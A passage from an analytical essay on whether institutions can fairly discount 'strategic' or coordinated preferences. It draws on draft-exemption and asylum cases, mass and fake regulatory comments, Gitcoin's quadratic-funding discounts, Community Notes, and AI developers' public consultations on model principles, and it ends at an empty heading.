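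A sincerity test would also fail to identify a young man who read about pacifism to avoid the draft and came to believe in it, because his belief is now sincere. American courts stopped looking for strategic convictions without solving the problem, and relied on objectors' other duties to make the exemption less attractive. By the Vietnam era, the law required two years of civilian work from men who objected to all military service.

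That approach is much like changing a voting rule so that voters gain nothing by exaggerating. It works less well when the benefit is influence itself, because the district cannot ask the lakeside households to do two years of something else in return for a higher water level.

### Objecting to one war

In *Gillette v. United States* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the exemption for conscientious objectors covered only people who opposed "war in any form". Guy Gillette was willing to fight in defence of his country or in a peacekeeping war sponsored by the United Nations, but not in Vietnam. Louis Negre, whose case the Court decided at the same time, was a devout Catholic who believed he had a duty to distinguish just wars from unjust ones and refuse to fight in the latter. The government did not dispute that both men were sincere, but they lost because they objected only to particular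 wars.

Justice Thurgood Marshall's majority opinion comes close to stating the discretion premise. He noted that people object to a particular war for an almost limitless variety of reasons, that conscience and ordinary political disagreement may look alike, and that people's views may change as the war does. He warned that if boards had to sort such claims, they might favour applicants who were "more articulate, better educated, or better counseled". They might also favour claims that resembled conventional religion over equally sincere claims that did not. Marshall therefore kept the line Congress had drawn, because boards could apply it more evenly.

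But that line also treated some sincere people worse than others. In his dissent, Douglas described the Catholic teaching that a person has a moral duty to take part in just wars and to refuse unjust ones, and must decide by his own conscience whether a war is just. A Catholic who followed this teaching could not qualify for the exemption, although a Quaker who followed his own church's teaching could. The majority acknowledged this effect but held that Congress had neutral reasons for the rule, including fairness in deciding who has to serve.

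*Gillette* supports the claim that discretion is dangerous, and it also shows judges using that claim to defend an exclusion. Negre, who was excluded, belonged to one of the largest and oldest churches in the country, not to a new or marginal group. From 1917 to 1971, the main advantage went to people whose convictions took the form of absolute opposition to war, which the old peace churches had worked out long before there was a federal draft.

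There are few figures on who benefited. The Quaker organisation Quaker Voice reports that by 1972 there were more than 130 exemptions for conscientious objectors for every 100 inductions, and that most applicants were either nonreligious or from churches that were not pacifist. This suggests that the exemption had become far more accessible to people outside the peace churches. However, the ratio would also rise if the army drafted fewer men, and a description of the applicants does not show who succeeded. Measuring bias would require approval rates for Quakers, Catholics and nonreligious applicants who offered similar evidence of sincerity.

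### Convictions adopted after leaving home

Asylum law creates a similar incentive. A refugee is someone with a well-founded fear of persecution at home, and a person can acquire such a fear after leaving, for example by joining an opposition movement abroad or converting to a religion that their government punishes. An official may suspect that they did so to get asylum.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Bundesamt für Fremdenwesen und Asyl contre JF* (C-222/22, 2024) concerns an Iranian man in Austria. After the Austrian authorities rejected his first asylum application, he applied again, saying he had since become a Christian. The authorities accepted that his conversion was genuine and gave him a temporary residence permit and subsidiary protection, a status for people who would face serious harm at home but do not count as refugees. They did not recognise him as a refugee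 because Austrian law required a newly adopted conviction to continue one the applicant had already held in his home country.

Austria had relied on an EU directive that let member states restrict refugee status when someone applied again because of circumstances he had created by his own decision. The Court rejected Austria's requirement, holding that the directive does not allow authorities to presume that every such application is abusive, as Raimondo and Rizzuto explain in *With or without prejudice to the Geneva Convention*. Authorities must assess each application individually, according to EMN Belgium's summary of the judgment. An official may therefore still conclude that a particular applicant set out to exploit the procedure, but only with evidence about that applicant.

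The continuity requirement clearly favours old convictions, and persecution makes it harder to meet. If a government punishes Christians, someone drawn to Christianity has good reason to hide his interest or avoid thinking about it until he leaves the country. The applicants with the strongest grounds for fear may therefore be the least able to show that they held the conviction at home. The tenants have a milder version of this problem, because people who could never use the shore had little reason to tell anyone that they wanted to.

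Defenders of the requirement can reply that it protects applicants who fled because of long-held convictions. If conversion after arrival reliably led to refugee status, many people might convert to obtain it, and officials might then doubt every convert. This serious concern is also the best justification for a strategic-preference filter. But a presumption of abuse places the whole burden on sincere converts, and the authorities in this case had already decided that the applicant was sincere.

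The case also shows that a person's need can be judged separately from his motive. If another applicant converted only to obtain asylum, and his government found out and would imprison him, he would be in just as much danger as a sincere convert. The lakeside households' anguish is also real, whatever their reason for acquiring it, and the district could help them without giving them extra influence over the reservoir. Austria made a similar distinction when it gave the convert protection but withheld the better status.

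In this judgment, the Court interpreted Directive 2011/95/EU, which new EU rules replaced in 2026. It assessed a continuity requirement under the old law, so its ruling does not by itself settle how authorities must treat converts under the new rules.

### Organised letters to regulators

Draft boards and asylum offices judge one person at a time, but American regulators have to consider many people's preferences at once, which makes them more like the water district. When a federal agency proposes a rule, it usually has to invite written comments from the public and consider the relevant ones. Campaign groups ask their supporters to send letters, often with identical wording.

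When an agency receives many copies of the same letter, it is supposed to look for facts and arguments rather than count the copies as votes, and further copies add no new argument. A rule of this kind discounts coordination without accusing anyone of insincerity, but it may affect a movement with more members than experts in much the same way as a rule that did.

*Lost in the Flood*, by Balla, Beck and colleagues, examines how the Environmental Protection Agency responded to mass comment campaigns. The published version covers 1,049 campaigns in 22 rulemakings between 2012 and 2017. The agency replied to the vast majority of the campaigns, though it cited them less often than other comments. The campaigns' requests had little consistent relationship to the content of the final rules.

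Businesses seem to have more influence on agency rules than other commenters do. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) analysed almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001. It found that comments from businesses, but not from others, influenced the final rules, and that this influence grew as businesses made up a larger share of the commenters.

A similar difference appears at a later stage, when the White House's Office of Management and Budget reviews a draft rule. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) studied more than 1,500 regulations that went through this review. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups had lobbied the office, but not when only public interest groups had. Some of this correlation could arise because businesses lobby when they think a change is likely.

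These studies are consistent with the bias premise, but they do not show that agencies distrust organised citizens, because the content of the comments may explain much of the difference. Prasad, in *Are Agencies Responsive to Mass Comment Campaigns*, reports that the average campaign comment is 223 words long, which leaves little room for technical detail. *When Will They Listen*, published by the Mercatus Center, found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised about economically important rules. Agencies made changes more than half the time when a commenter only wanted clearer language, and significantly less often when the comment was about substance. A company whose engineers can point to an unworkable definition is asking for something much easier to grant than a new policy.

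It is also unclear whether giving mass campaigns less weight mainly hurts newly organised groups. Prasad reports the number of campaigns by type of sponsor.

| Sponsor | Campaigns | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental groups | 411 | 59% |
| Unions, general liberal organisations and other public interest groups | 82 | 12% |
| Agriculture, energy and other industries | 198 | 29% |

By this count, advocacy groups and unions sponsored about 71% of the campaigns, so they have more to lose if agencies disregard how many letters they receive. But many environmental organisations have existed for decades and employ their own lawyers, so comparing business with public interest groups is only a rough substitute for comparing old groups with new ones. Industry also ran nearly 200 campaigns, so outsiders are not the only groups that use coordinated letters.

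### What an agency should do with identical letters

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, issued *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021), which distinguishes three kinds of comments that can arrive together in large numbers. A draft of the guidance defines mass comments as those that members of the public submit in large volumes, including identical ones. Software writes the substance of computer-generated comments, and falsely attributed comments carry the names of people who did not send them.

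For mass comments, the Administrative Conference of the United States recommends software that groups duplicates, and suggests that agencies encourage many people to sign one comment. Neither step requires an official to decide why anyone commented. An agency can still count 40,000 tenants who sign one letter, but if each tenant sends a copy and the agency removes the duplicates without counting them, the letter looks like the work of one person.

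In a statement that Free Press published, a group of advocacy organisations welcomed the draft guidance's attempt to distinguish real comments from fake ones, but worried that it might still treat mass comments as a disruption. They argued that open participation is especially important for communities of colour, which harmful policies affect disproportionately.

The Center for Progressive Reform argues that an agency should not dismiss a comment because a group suggested the wording, since well-funded companies pay professionals to write theirs. Suppose that twenty landowners settle their differences privately and have a lawyer submit one document for them, while twenty tenants each send a letter that their union drafted. Both groups coordinated, but a test for repeated wording would flag only the tenants, because only their coordination is visible in the file.

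Duplicated wording is weak evidence about motive. If 20 tenants send letters with the same wording, an agency can reasonably read the shared argument once, record how many people endorsed it, and draw no conclusion about whether they are sincere.

### The fake net-neutrality comments

The opposite danger became obvious in 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) considered repealing its net-neutrality rules. These barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, or charging companies for faster delivery. The FCC received more than 22 million comments. An investigation by the New York Attorney General found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, 2021).

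The broadband industry paid for 8.5 million fake comments supporting the repeal of net neutrality rules. According to Common Dreams (2021), the money went through Broadband for America, a nonprofit whose members include AT&T, Charter and Comcast. The campaign cost $4.2 million, or about 50 cents per fake comment. BuzzFeed News reports that the industry's fake comments made up nearly 40% of all the comments the FCC received. The Washington Examiner adds that the same campaign produced half a million letters to Congress.

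The industry hired companies to recruit real people with gift cards and prize draws, but nearly all of the companies made up the responses instead. Fierce Network quotes the Attorney General's finding that Broadband for America wanted to "manufacture" the appearance of grassroots support and give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for repeal.

The campaign is strong evidence that a system that doesn't screen claims can also favour established interests. A new tenants' union would struggle to raise $4.2 million, and it has to persuade each of its supporters.

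The campaign of fake comments to the FCC is weaker evidence for screening by motive. The invented commenters had no preferences, so the FCC could have caught them by checking that each sender existed and had agreed to the comment. That check would treat a landowner and a tenant alike. It would have been less effective against the industry's original plan, which was to give real people gift cards for putting their names to comments. Some of them would not have cared about the issue, and others might have fully agreed with the comment.

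The industry paid for slightly less than half of the nearly 18 million fake comments, and the Attorney General found fakes on both sides. The fakes may not have changed the outcome, since the finding about "cover" suggests that the industry already expected the chairman to favour repeal. Balla and colleagues' results also give some reason to doubt that the number of comments influences agencies much. But the fakes outnumbered the roughly 4 million real comments by more than four to one, which made it easier to dismiss people who had organised honestly.

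### From individual cases to a whole population

The draft, asylum and comment cases are useful partly because officials had to make the tests work in practice. The sect rule and the continuity requirement show that serious institutions do adopt tests that favour older convictions, and the *Gillette* opinion shows that experienced judges worry about discretion. But someone looking for problems with motive tests would naturally pick these cases. They cannot show how often such tests go wrong, because an office that screened motives fairly for fifty years would produce few famous lawsuits.

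Court records also omit many of a draft board's errors, because men who were wrongly exempted had no reason to challenge the decision. If a board made 50 wrongful refusals and 50 wrongful exemptions, only the refusals could reach a judge, and the case law would make the board look far too strict. Men who never applied because they knew their church did not qualify would not appear in the records at all. These gaps distort the evidence in both directions, so a reader cannot simply adjust for them.

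A better study would take a random sample of old draft or asylum files, including successful claims, and remove every reference to the applicant's church or organisation. New reviewers would then judge each applicant's sincerity from what remained. If they agreed with the original decisions equally often for established and new groups, that would count against the premise that officials were biased. If the officials had refused many more applicants from new groups whom the reviewers found sincere, that would support the premise far better than any collection of lawsuits.

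Filtering a population's preferences is harder than judging individual applicants. In *Seeger*, the Court noted that the boards reviewing claims could draw on hearing officers and the Federal Bureau of Investigation. A district with 100 residents might manage a short interview with each of them, but an agency with 22 million comments cannot interview every commenter. Nor could a system meant to combine the preferences of everyone alive, unless it could examine people's minds as Yudkowsky imagined. Otherwise, it would have to rely on signs that are easy to check, such as recency and coordination.

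Errors also have different consequences in an aggregate. When a draft board wrongly refused one Catholic, it mainly harmed him and did not strengthen a Quaker's claim. But removing one group's preferences from an aggregate gives the others more weight, which is how uneven errors turned an equal split into 61 to 39 in the earlier example.

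## Deployed systems that discount coordinated support, and AI developers' public consultations

Some online platforms already use formulas to discount coordinated support among thousands of people at a time. Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform for open-source software, has tried several. It had distributed $60 million over 20 rounds by mid-2024, according to its *GG20 reflections insights and future plans*. Because Gitcoin's users express support by giving money, it is possible to calculate how much each discount costs a group.

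### How quadratic funding rewards a crowd

Gitcoin's users give to projects they like, and a pool of money from foundations and companies tops up their gifts. It divides the pool by quadratic funding, a method that Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl introduced in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018). A project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions:

F = (√c1 + √c2 + … + √cn)²

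Here c1 to cn are the individual gifts. If 100 unconnected people give $1 each, the square roots add up to 100 and the project gets the square of that, $10,000, of which $9,900 is matching money. If one person gives $100, the project gets only that $100. The formula therefore rewards a project much more for having many supporters than for having rich ones.

The matching money is meant to correct for donors who give only what a project is worth to them and ignore its value to everyone else, which leaves useful projects with too little. The correction is exact if donors are selfish and act separately. But if the platform decides that the 100 people are one cluster and treats their gifts as a single gift of $100, the matching money falls from $9,900 to zero.

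The original formula assumes there is enough money to pay all the matching it calculates, but Gitcoin's pool is fixed, usually at $50,000 to $200,000 a round. Gitcoin scales every project's matching up or down to fit the pool, so discounting one group's support raises the other groups' share. Suppose the water district uses the formula to divide $2,750. The 40 landowners give $1 each to a meadow canal, which receives $1,560 in matching, and the 35 tenants give $1 each to public taps, which receive $1,190. If the district then treats the tenants as one cluster, the taps receive no matching and the canal receives the whole $2,750.

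### Discounts for connected donors

Without any discount, two people can exploit the formula. If each gives $10,000 to a fake project they control, the project earns $20,000 in matching. In *Pairwise coordination subsidies*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed limiting how much any two people can earn together.

His method treats matching money as a sum over pairs of donors. Two people who give $1 each to a project earn it $2, and 100 donors make 4,950 pairs, which gives the same $9,900 as before. Buterin multiplies each pair's payment by

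M/(M + T)

where T measures how much the two people's gifts overlap across all projects, and M is a number the platform chooses. If M is 10, the two fraudsters earn slightly less than $20 instead of $20,000.

The same rule can also reduce funding for an honest group. Suppose 100 tenants each give $1 to the same ten projects. T is 10 for every pair of tenants, so each project receives $4,950 instead of $9,900. If 100 strangers have only one $1 project in common, T is 1 and that project receives $9,000. A fake project would also receive $9,000 if 100 fake accounts each gave it $1. The rule reduces funding most when contributors have large overlapping sums, which are typical of some frauds and of any group with a broad shared programme.

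A reader of Buterin's proposal raised much the same objection. People who care about climate change might all support the same projects without coordinating, and the rule would still discount their support. A respondent conceded that the rule penalises genuinely strong preferences more than the original formula, but called the penalty on tribes "a benefit, not a cost". The respondent argued that close-knit groups already have ways to cooperate, such as social pressure, so they need less help than people who rarely agree.

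That argument applies better to the landowners than to the tenants. An old association with dues and a treasurer could pay for a canal itself, while a two-year-old union may be able to exert plenty of social pressure but have no money. If the aim is to subsidise groups that cannot easily pay for things themselves, the discount should depend on their resources, but Buterin's formula bases it only on how much their members' giving overlaps.

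Gitcoin introduced a limit on each pair's subsidy in its third round, according to *Review of Gitcoin Quadratic Funding Round 3* (2019). An analysis of the seventh round, posted in the same *Pairwise coordination subsidies* discussion, compared the results with what the ordinary formula would have paid. More projects lost money than gained it, and those that lost tended to have fewer contributions. But no project lost more than about $100, so the limit seems to have had little effect on honest groups in that round.

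Gitcoin later adopted a stronger discount. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025) shows that the ordinary formula fails even when nobody cheats. If donors also give for their friends' sake, the formula counts some benefits more than once and pays too much. In the paper's example, one project would benefit two people and another would benefit only one, but that person has many friends who donate on his behalf. If he has enough friends, his project receives the entire pool.

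Their remedy requires knowing who is connected to whom. Gitcoin first looked at public records of the events people had attended and the organisations they had joined, but only about 20% of donors had any such record. It settled on grouping donors by the projects they support. For each pair of groups, the formula includes only people who belong to one group and not the other. A project gains matching money only if it has supporters on both sides.

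If 100 tenants gave only to the taps, the published formula would give the taps no matching money, because the tenants would all belong to a single group. Suppose each tenant gives another dollar elsewhere, half of them to the garden plots and half to the shore. Each tenant's gift to the taps now counts at half weight in each of her two groups, so the taps have $25 of support from the garden group and $25 from the shore group. The formula takes the square root of 25 × 25 and counts the result once in each direction, which adds 50. The taps' score therefore rises from 0 to 50, even though the same tenants want the taps for the same reasons.

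### A new association or a fraud ring

These formulas do not distinguish a new association from a fraud ring, because in both, many accounts appear at about the same time, support the same project and have little other history. Miller, Weyl and Erichsen (2023), in *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding*, write that mathematically there is "no difference between 'good' natural coordination and 'bad' planned coordination". They conclude that preventing attacks by fake accounts is important but not sufficient, and that the formula itself should give more to projects with diverse supporters. Using such a formula removes the need to judge motives, but it also means giving up the distinction that a strategic-preference filter is supposed to make.

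Gitcoin tries to detect fake donors separately. In its twentieth round, in spring 2024, it used a model that compares each wallet (a blockchain account) with those of known humans and known fakes. Gitcoin's *GG20 Program Round Matching Results* reports that the model rated 42.39% of participating wallets as very likely to be fake, and that Gitcoin excluded them from matching. It also reports that the model sometimes misclassifies new users as fake.

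If that percentage applies to the 28,393 donors in the round's main programme, Gitcoin excluded about 12,000 wallets. Even if the model was right about 95% of them, around 600 real donors lost their matching money. The excluded wallets supplied 22.55% of the donations, so on average each gave about 40% as much as a wallet that passed. One would expect this from a fraudster spreading money across many accounts, but also from newcomers with little to spend.

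The discount for connected donors also surprised some honest participants. WalletX reported that it had attracted the most donors in its category, 689, and the most money, but it came second in matching funds. Another team ranked 20th in its category by both contributors and donations but 46th in matching. One of the rule's designers explained that it gives donors who support only one project "less sway", so recruiting people new to the platform may have had less effect.

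The same discussion shows how a history on the platform can help a project. When someone suspected that two projects had done well because their founders were friends of Gitcoin's, a member of the Gitcoin team replied that they had contributed to the Ethereum community for many years and earned support from across it. That is a legitimate reason for a project to do well, but a new project could be just as useful and not have had time to build such support.

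Gitcoin therefore provides some evidence for the bias premise, because newcomers' support tends to count for less than that of experienced donors. The evidence for projects is mixed. WalletX was competing with other hackathon projects, so the money it missed did not obviously go to an older organisation. Gitcoin also found that the discount tends to move money from the top projects to less popular ones.

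Miller and Kanich interviewed eight people who managed funding rounds but were not employed by Gitcoin, and six complained that the ordinary formula favoured the most popular projects. One said that some teams were better at marketing than at building things. Projects with money for advertising could attract donors whether or not they did useful work, so removing the discount would give an advantage to groups that can afford publicity.

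All eight managers thought the new rule distributed money better. But one pointed out that if several people independently conclude that the same projects are good, they "start getting penalized". Half also worried that the rule gave people less reason to take part. Since late 2023, 32 of Gitcoin's 38 rounds have used the rule or a blend of it with ordinary quadratic funding. Those 32 rounds distributed around $4 million of the about $4.5 million given out across all 38.

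These results come from the rule's designers, one of whom worked part-time for Gitcoin. Miller and colleagues deliberately did not interview donors or grant recipients, who might have favoured whichever rule paid their projects more. That is sensible, but it leaves out the people most likely to notice a wrongful discount. In simulations with 25 donors, the new rule produced more total benefit than the ordinary one, but with a single project and no fixed funding pool, the simulations cannot show whether the discount moves money from new groups to established ones.

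A platform could find out by auditing a sample of heavily discounted groups, as the water district would have to do to check its own filter. Gitcoin's two tests also suggest that it is useful to consider fake accounts separately from real people who agree. Excluding fake accounts is easy to justify if the model is accurate, because they have no preferences to protect. Discounting real people because they agree requires a separate argument.

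### Requiring agreement between opponents

Other systems require support from people who usually disagree, instead of looking for coordination. Community Notes, which began on the social network X, lets users write notes that correct or add context to posts. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) explains that a note appears only if it wins support from raters who tend to disagree about other notes. Both X and Meta use this kind of rule.

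The main component uses matrix factorisation to estimate each rater's and each note's position on a scale of opinion from who rated which notes as helpful. These positions predict how much support a note would get just from raters who share its viewpoint, and the note needs enough support beyond that. A thousand extra ratings from one side therefore do little for a partisan note, whether they come from a campaign or from people acting alone.

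The rule makes it harder to push a note through, but an organised minority can still block one. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) simulated 10,750 raters and 20,000 notes. Some raters coordinated to mark down helpful notes from a targeted group and rated everything else honestly. When they made up about 20% of raters, none of the targeted group's helpful notes appeared, while other notes were unaffected. X has added further components to deal with rating brigades, so the proportion needed on the real platform may differ.

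A power to block change helps those who benefit from the status quo. If the district required agreement across the valley before changing how it used the reservoir, the landowners could keep their spring flow by refusing any change. The tenants could block new proposals too, but they would still have no taps. The landowners' advantage comes from the existing arrangement, so even a perfectly accurate rule for detecting coordination would not remove it.

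Agreement between opponents also means something different for preferences than for facts. If people who rarely agree both find a factual note helpful, that is some evidence that the note is accurate. If landowners and tenants both want a bathing beach, that shows the beach is widely acceptable, but not that their preference is more authentic than one only the tenants hold.

AI developers have used a similar rule. In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. They used the results to train an experimental model with Constitutional AI, a method that steers a model with a written list of principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how they chose which principles to include.

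Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and can add their own. Software sorted participants into two opinion groups by their votes, one nearly twice the size of the other. Each statement's score was the estimated share of the first group that agreed with it multiplied by the estimated share of the second group that did. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own list. The resulting cut-off score was 0.723.

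Unlike a majority vote, this method can reject a statement that a large majority supports. Suppose one group is exactly twice the size of the other. A statement supported by 95% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller one has about 87% support overall, but it scores 0.665 and fails. A statement with 87% support in each group scores 0.757 and passes. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as "a kind of rule by the majority", which is true only in the sense that most participants supported the principles that passed.

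Some of the statements that failed had little support anywhere, such as a proposal that AI should be an ordained minister. Others divided the two groups, including one that put the common good ahead of individual preferences or rights and one that put personal responsibility and liberty ahead of collective welfare. The researchers had written both of these among 21 examples to start the process, so their failure was not a defeat for any organised group. It shows that the rule tends to leave out principles on which people are deeply divided, whichever side the principles favour.

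The rule protects a minority only if the software identifies it as a group. Suppose one opinion group has 650 people and the other has 350, and 50 members of the larger group belong to a new movement. Those 50 all oppose a statement that everyone else supports. The statement scores 0.92 and passes easily, because 600 of the 650 agree with it. If the software had put the 50 in a group of their own, the score would have been zero. New movements are often small at first, so a method that finds only two broad groups may give them no protection.

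### Who takes part and what developers discard

A survey company recruited Huang and colleagues' 1,002 participants to represent US adults by age, gender, income and region. The researchers accepted only people who had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and read news about it, because pilots without this screen had attracted more spam. They did not expect the screen to bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT or used it. But many people who have heard of something never discuss it, so the screen may have excluded more people than that figure suggests.

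Participants submitted 1,127 statements, and the researchers kept 275 after moderation. They set their criteria in advance, drawing on existing guidelines for Polis. They removed statements that were duplicates, nonsensical, hateful or offensive, irrelevant, or too badly phrased to understand, and rewrote others where they could. Huang and colleagues published these criteria, along with anonymised data and the code they used to select statements.

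Removing a duplicate statement does its author little harm if another statement expresses the same idea. The researchers also merged similar statements later, so that an idea would not gain extra weight just because many people had suggested it. This is a sensible way to handle repetition, and the votes still showed how widely people supported the idea.

Judging relevance takes more discretion. For example, the organisers removed a statement that AI should report illegal activity, because training a model on a list of principles could not give it any means of reporting. That is a fair technical reason, but the participant may have been asking for a different kind of system, and the removal meant that nobody could vote on that request. A group that knew how Constitutional AI worked could have worded its request to meet the relevance criterion.

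OpenAI has instead asked people to react to examples. Its Model Spec sets out how it wants its models to behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), published in February, reports pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, reports a larger exercise.

About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part in the August exercise, about a third of them in the United States. They had to read English but could explain their views in their own language. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had chosen because people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. They ranked four possible responses to each prompt and explained their choices.

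OpenAI then had a model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time, and the disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The model had already been trained on human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the document, so some of the agreement may reflect that training rather than the text.

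OpenAI used an automated process and a researcher who read the responses as a whole to turn the disagreements into proposed changes. Staff then weighed the proposals in an internal review against safety policy, planned product changes and risks that the survey could not reveal, such as mass manipulation. OpenAI adopted some proposals, postponed others and set the rest aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. It was less willing to change its highest-level rules.

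OpenAI therefore had a great deal of discretion, mostly before and after participants stated their preferences. It chose the prompts, decided which disagreements to pursue and had the final say on every change. It focused on widely shared preferences and left disagreements among participants for later research. It acknowledged that it had not asked participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant. It released participants' responses, so outsiders can compare its proposals with what people said.

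This discretion could favour established interests even if OpenAI never judged anyone's motives. The existing Model Spec stayed in force unless a proposal passed internal review, so a preference that OpenAI set aside had no effect, however sincere it was. Some caution is reasonable, since a company that adopted every popular suggestion could make its models less safe. But this caution means that a newly formed preference can have very little influence, even in a consultation that doesn't filter preferences.

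Neither the criteria that Huang and colleagues published nor OpenAI's account of its consultation includes a test of why people held their preferences. Both projects selected participants and decided which suggestions were usable, but neither tried to identify preferences that people had adopted to gain an advantage. They are therefore direct evidence about the discretion involved in consulting the public, but only indirect evidence about how a filter for strategic preferences would work.

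They also had less need for such a filter, because they recruited limited samples, which left groups with much less to gain from organising. If the district surveyed randomly chosen residents, the tenants' union could not increase its share of the answers by urging every member to respond. If each answer also counted equally, the lakeside households' anguish would not give them extra influence. As with the median, someone with enough money could still change what the whole population wanted.

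A developer that let anyone take part would lose this protection, and would probably need a way to handle fake accounts and organised campaigns. Miller, Kanich and Weyl (2024), in *A Case Study in Plural Governance Design*, suggest that Gitcoin's discount for connected donors could serve as a framework for public decisions in general, including those about AI alignment. If used for AI alignment, the discount could reduce a new movement's influence over how an AI system behaves because the movement's members agree on many issues.

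## Public criteria: what publication corrects and what it exposes

Huang and colleagues published the rules they used to discard statements, so outsiders could check whether they had followed them. A water district that discounts strategic preferences could do the same, but besides defining "strategic" it would have to state what evidence it accepts, how strong a strategic motive has to be, who bears the burden of proof, and how often it excludes members of each group. Officials keep their discretion on any point the district leaves out. For example, a district with a precise definition but no stated burden of proof could exclude everyone who fails to prove their preferences aren't strategic.

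### A model criterion

A short version for the valley might read:

1. A preference is strategic if the resident acquired or strengthened it mainly to gain an advantage over other residents in the sharing of water.
2. "Mainly" means that more than half of the preference's present strength comes from that purpose.
3. The district will consider what the resident has said and done, and what any group she belongs to has said about its aims.
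4. The district must show that the preference is more likely than not to be strategic. Residents do not have to prove that a preference is sincere or long-standing.
5. Every year the district will publish how many preferences it examined and excluded in each group, and how many of those decisions an independent audit found to be wrong.

The fourth clause makes a large difference because a flag alone would not meet the burden it places on the district. In the earlier example, the test for recency and coordination flagged 565 people, of whom only 160 had a strategic preference. But the burden also helps whoever leaves the least evidence, which in the valley means the landowners.

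The board should try the criterion on the landowners first, especially if most of its members are landowners. Suppose the landowners' association reminds its members every March that a meadow left dry for five years loses its claim on the water. Under the third clause, that reminder is evidence of strategy. The board could reasonably reply that the reminder explains how to keep a claim, not why anyone loves a flooded meadow. A member also may not share the association's motives, and nobody has shown that more than half of her attachment would disappear without the claim.

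Each of these replies applies equally to the tenants when the evidence is their organiser's remark about a common demand. If a board accepted the replies for the landowners but still discounted the tenants, it would have to defend the difference in public.

The trial also shows that the third clause is badly drafted, because it lets a group's tactics count against its members. The board could amend it to admit only evidence of the resident's own reasons. The lakeside households would still fail, because their training is evidence of their own reasons.

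### Reasons that the losers can accept

Health services have tried something similar when deciding which treatments to fund. The philosopher Norman Daniels and James Sabin proposed a framework for such decisions called accountability for reasonableness. According to *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?*, Daniels had concluded that theories of justice are too general to settle these disputes, so people who lose should at least be able to accept the authority of whoever decides.

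The framework's publicity condition requires decision-makers to make their decisions, and the reasons for them, accessible to the public. Its relevance condition requires reasons that fair-minded people can agree are relevant. *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions* describes fair-minded people as those who seek terms of cooperation they can justify to each other, and adds that this narrows controversy without eliminating it. The framework also requires a way to appeal decisions and someone to enforce the other conditions.

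In the valley, "the tenants only started asking two years ago" would be a weak reason under the relevance condition, because the tenants have no cause to accept a penalty for being new. "They trained themselves for the survey" is a stronger reason, and even a lakeside household could see why it matters, since it would presumably object if its neighbours did the same.

But the relevance condition may admit too many criteria. *If You're a Rawlsian, How Come You're So Close to Utilitarianism* argues that it allows long lists of them, and that the other conditions only partly restrain custom and vested interests. A fair-minded tenant might agree that heritage, jobs and length of residence are all relevant to sharing water. The board could then emphasise whichever one suited the landowners.

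Between 2006 and 2010, a research project introduced the framework in one health district each in Tanzania, Kenya and Zambia. Byskov, Marchal and colleagues (2014), in *The accountability for reasonableness approach to guide priority setting in health systems*, report that all three districts began to publicise their priorities more widely. The Tanzanian district translated its priorities into Kiswahili and posted them on notice boards, and the Zambian district used drama groups and community meetings. But none of the districts systematically communicated the reasons and criteria behind its decisions, which is the harder part of the publicity condition.

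Maluka, Kamuzora and colleagues (2011) looked more closely at the Tanzanian district in *Implementing accountability for reasonableness framework at district level in Tanzania*. Hospital workers welcomed the notices, but the chairman of a users' committee still did not know the hospital's priorities. Managers asked for comments but told the researchers they had received none. Some hospital workers said they were afraid to comment in writing because their superiors might recognise their handwriting.

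The district also struggled to involve the people whose views were meant to help decide which reasons were relevant. In 2008, its managers planned to invite representatives of women, young people and people living with HIV to planning meetings. Byskov and colleagues found from the meeting records that the managers did not invite them, because they felt they lacked the authority and the money. Such representatives eventually took part in planning for 2011/12. In the meantime, the managers visited twelve villages and used some of what they learned there.

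Members of the project helped introduce the framework and also evaluated it, which may have encouraged favourable answers. The disappointing findings are therefore more credible.

Richer health systems have had trouble with the same conditions. *Public involvement in the priority setting activities of a wait time management* found that the expert panels of an Ontario programme to reduce waiting times mostly relied on similar reasons, but did not try to state them explicitly or apply them consistently. The Dutch Healthcare Institute adopted the framework, but the results of price negotiations with drug companies remain secret. *Ethics of access to newly approved expensive medical treatments* points out that outsiders therefore cannot judge whether a decision to refuse a drug was reasonable.

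The best example of what publication can achieve is the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which decides which drugs the health service in England and Wales must fund. *An empirical ethics study of the coherence of NICE technology appraisal policy* (Charlton and DiStefano, 2024) examined 20 of its policy documents and identified 7 values, 63 principles and 176 more detailed standards. Most of the values fitted together, but some of the commitments conflicted, including those about giving priority to particular groups. This is the kind of double standard that the landowners' trial is meant to reveal, and the researchers could look for it only because NICE had written its policy down. But finding an inconsistency does not remove it, and the study notes that NICE has kept its legitimacy despite such problems.

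There is much less evidence that publication makes decisions fairer. *Evaluating healthcare priority setting at the meso level* reviewed 16 evaluations of how health bodies set priorities. Eleven judged the process only by procedural conditions such as publicity, not by its consequences, though a district could meet every such condition and still exclude the wrong people.

### Norms hidden in training data

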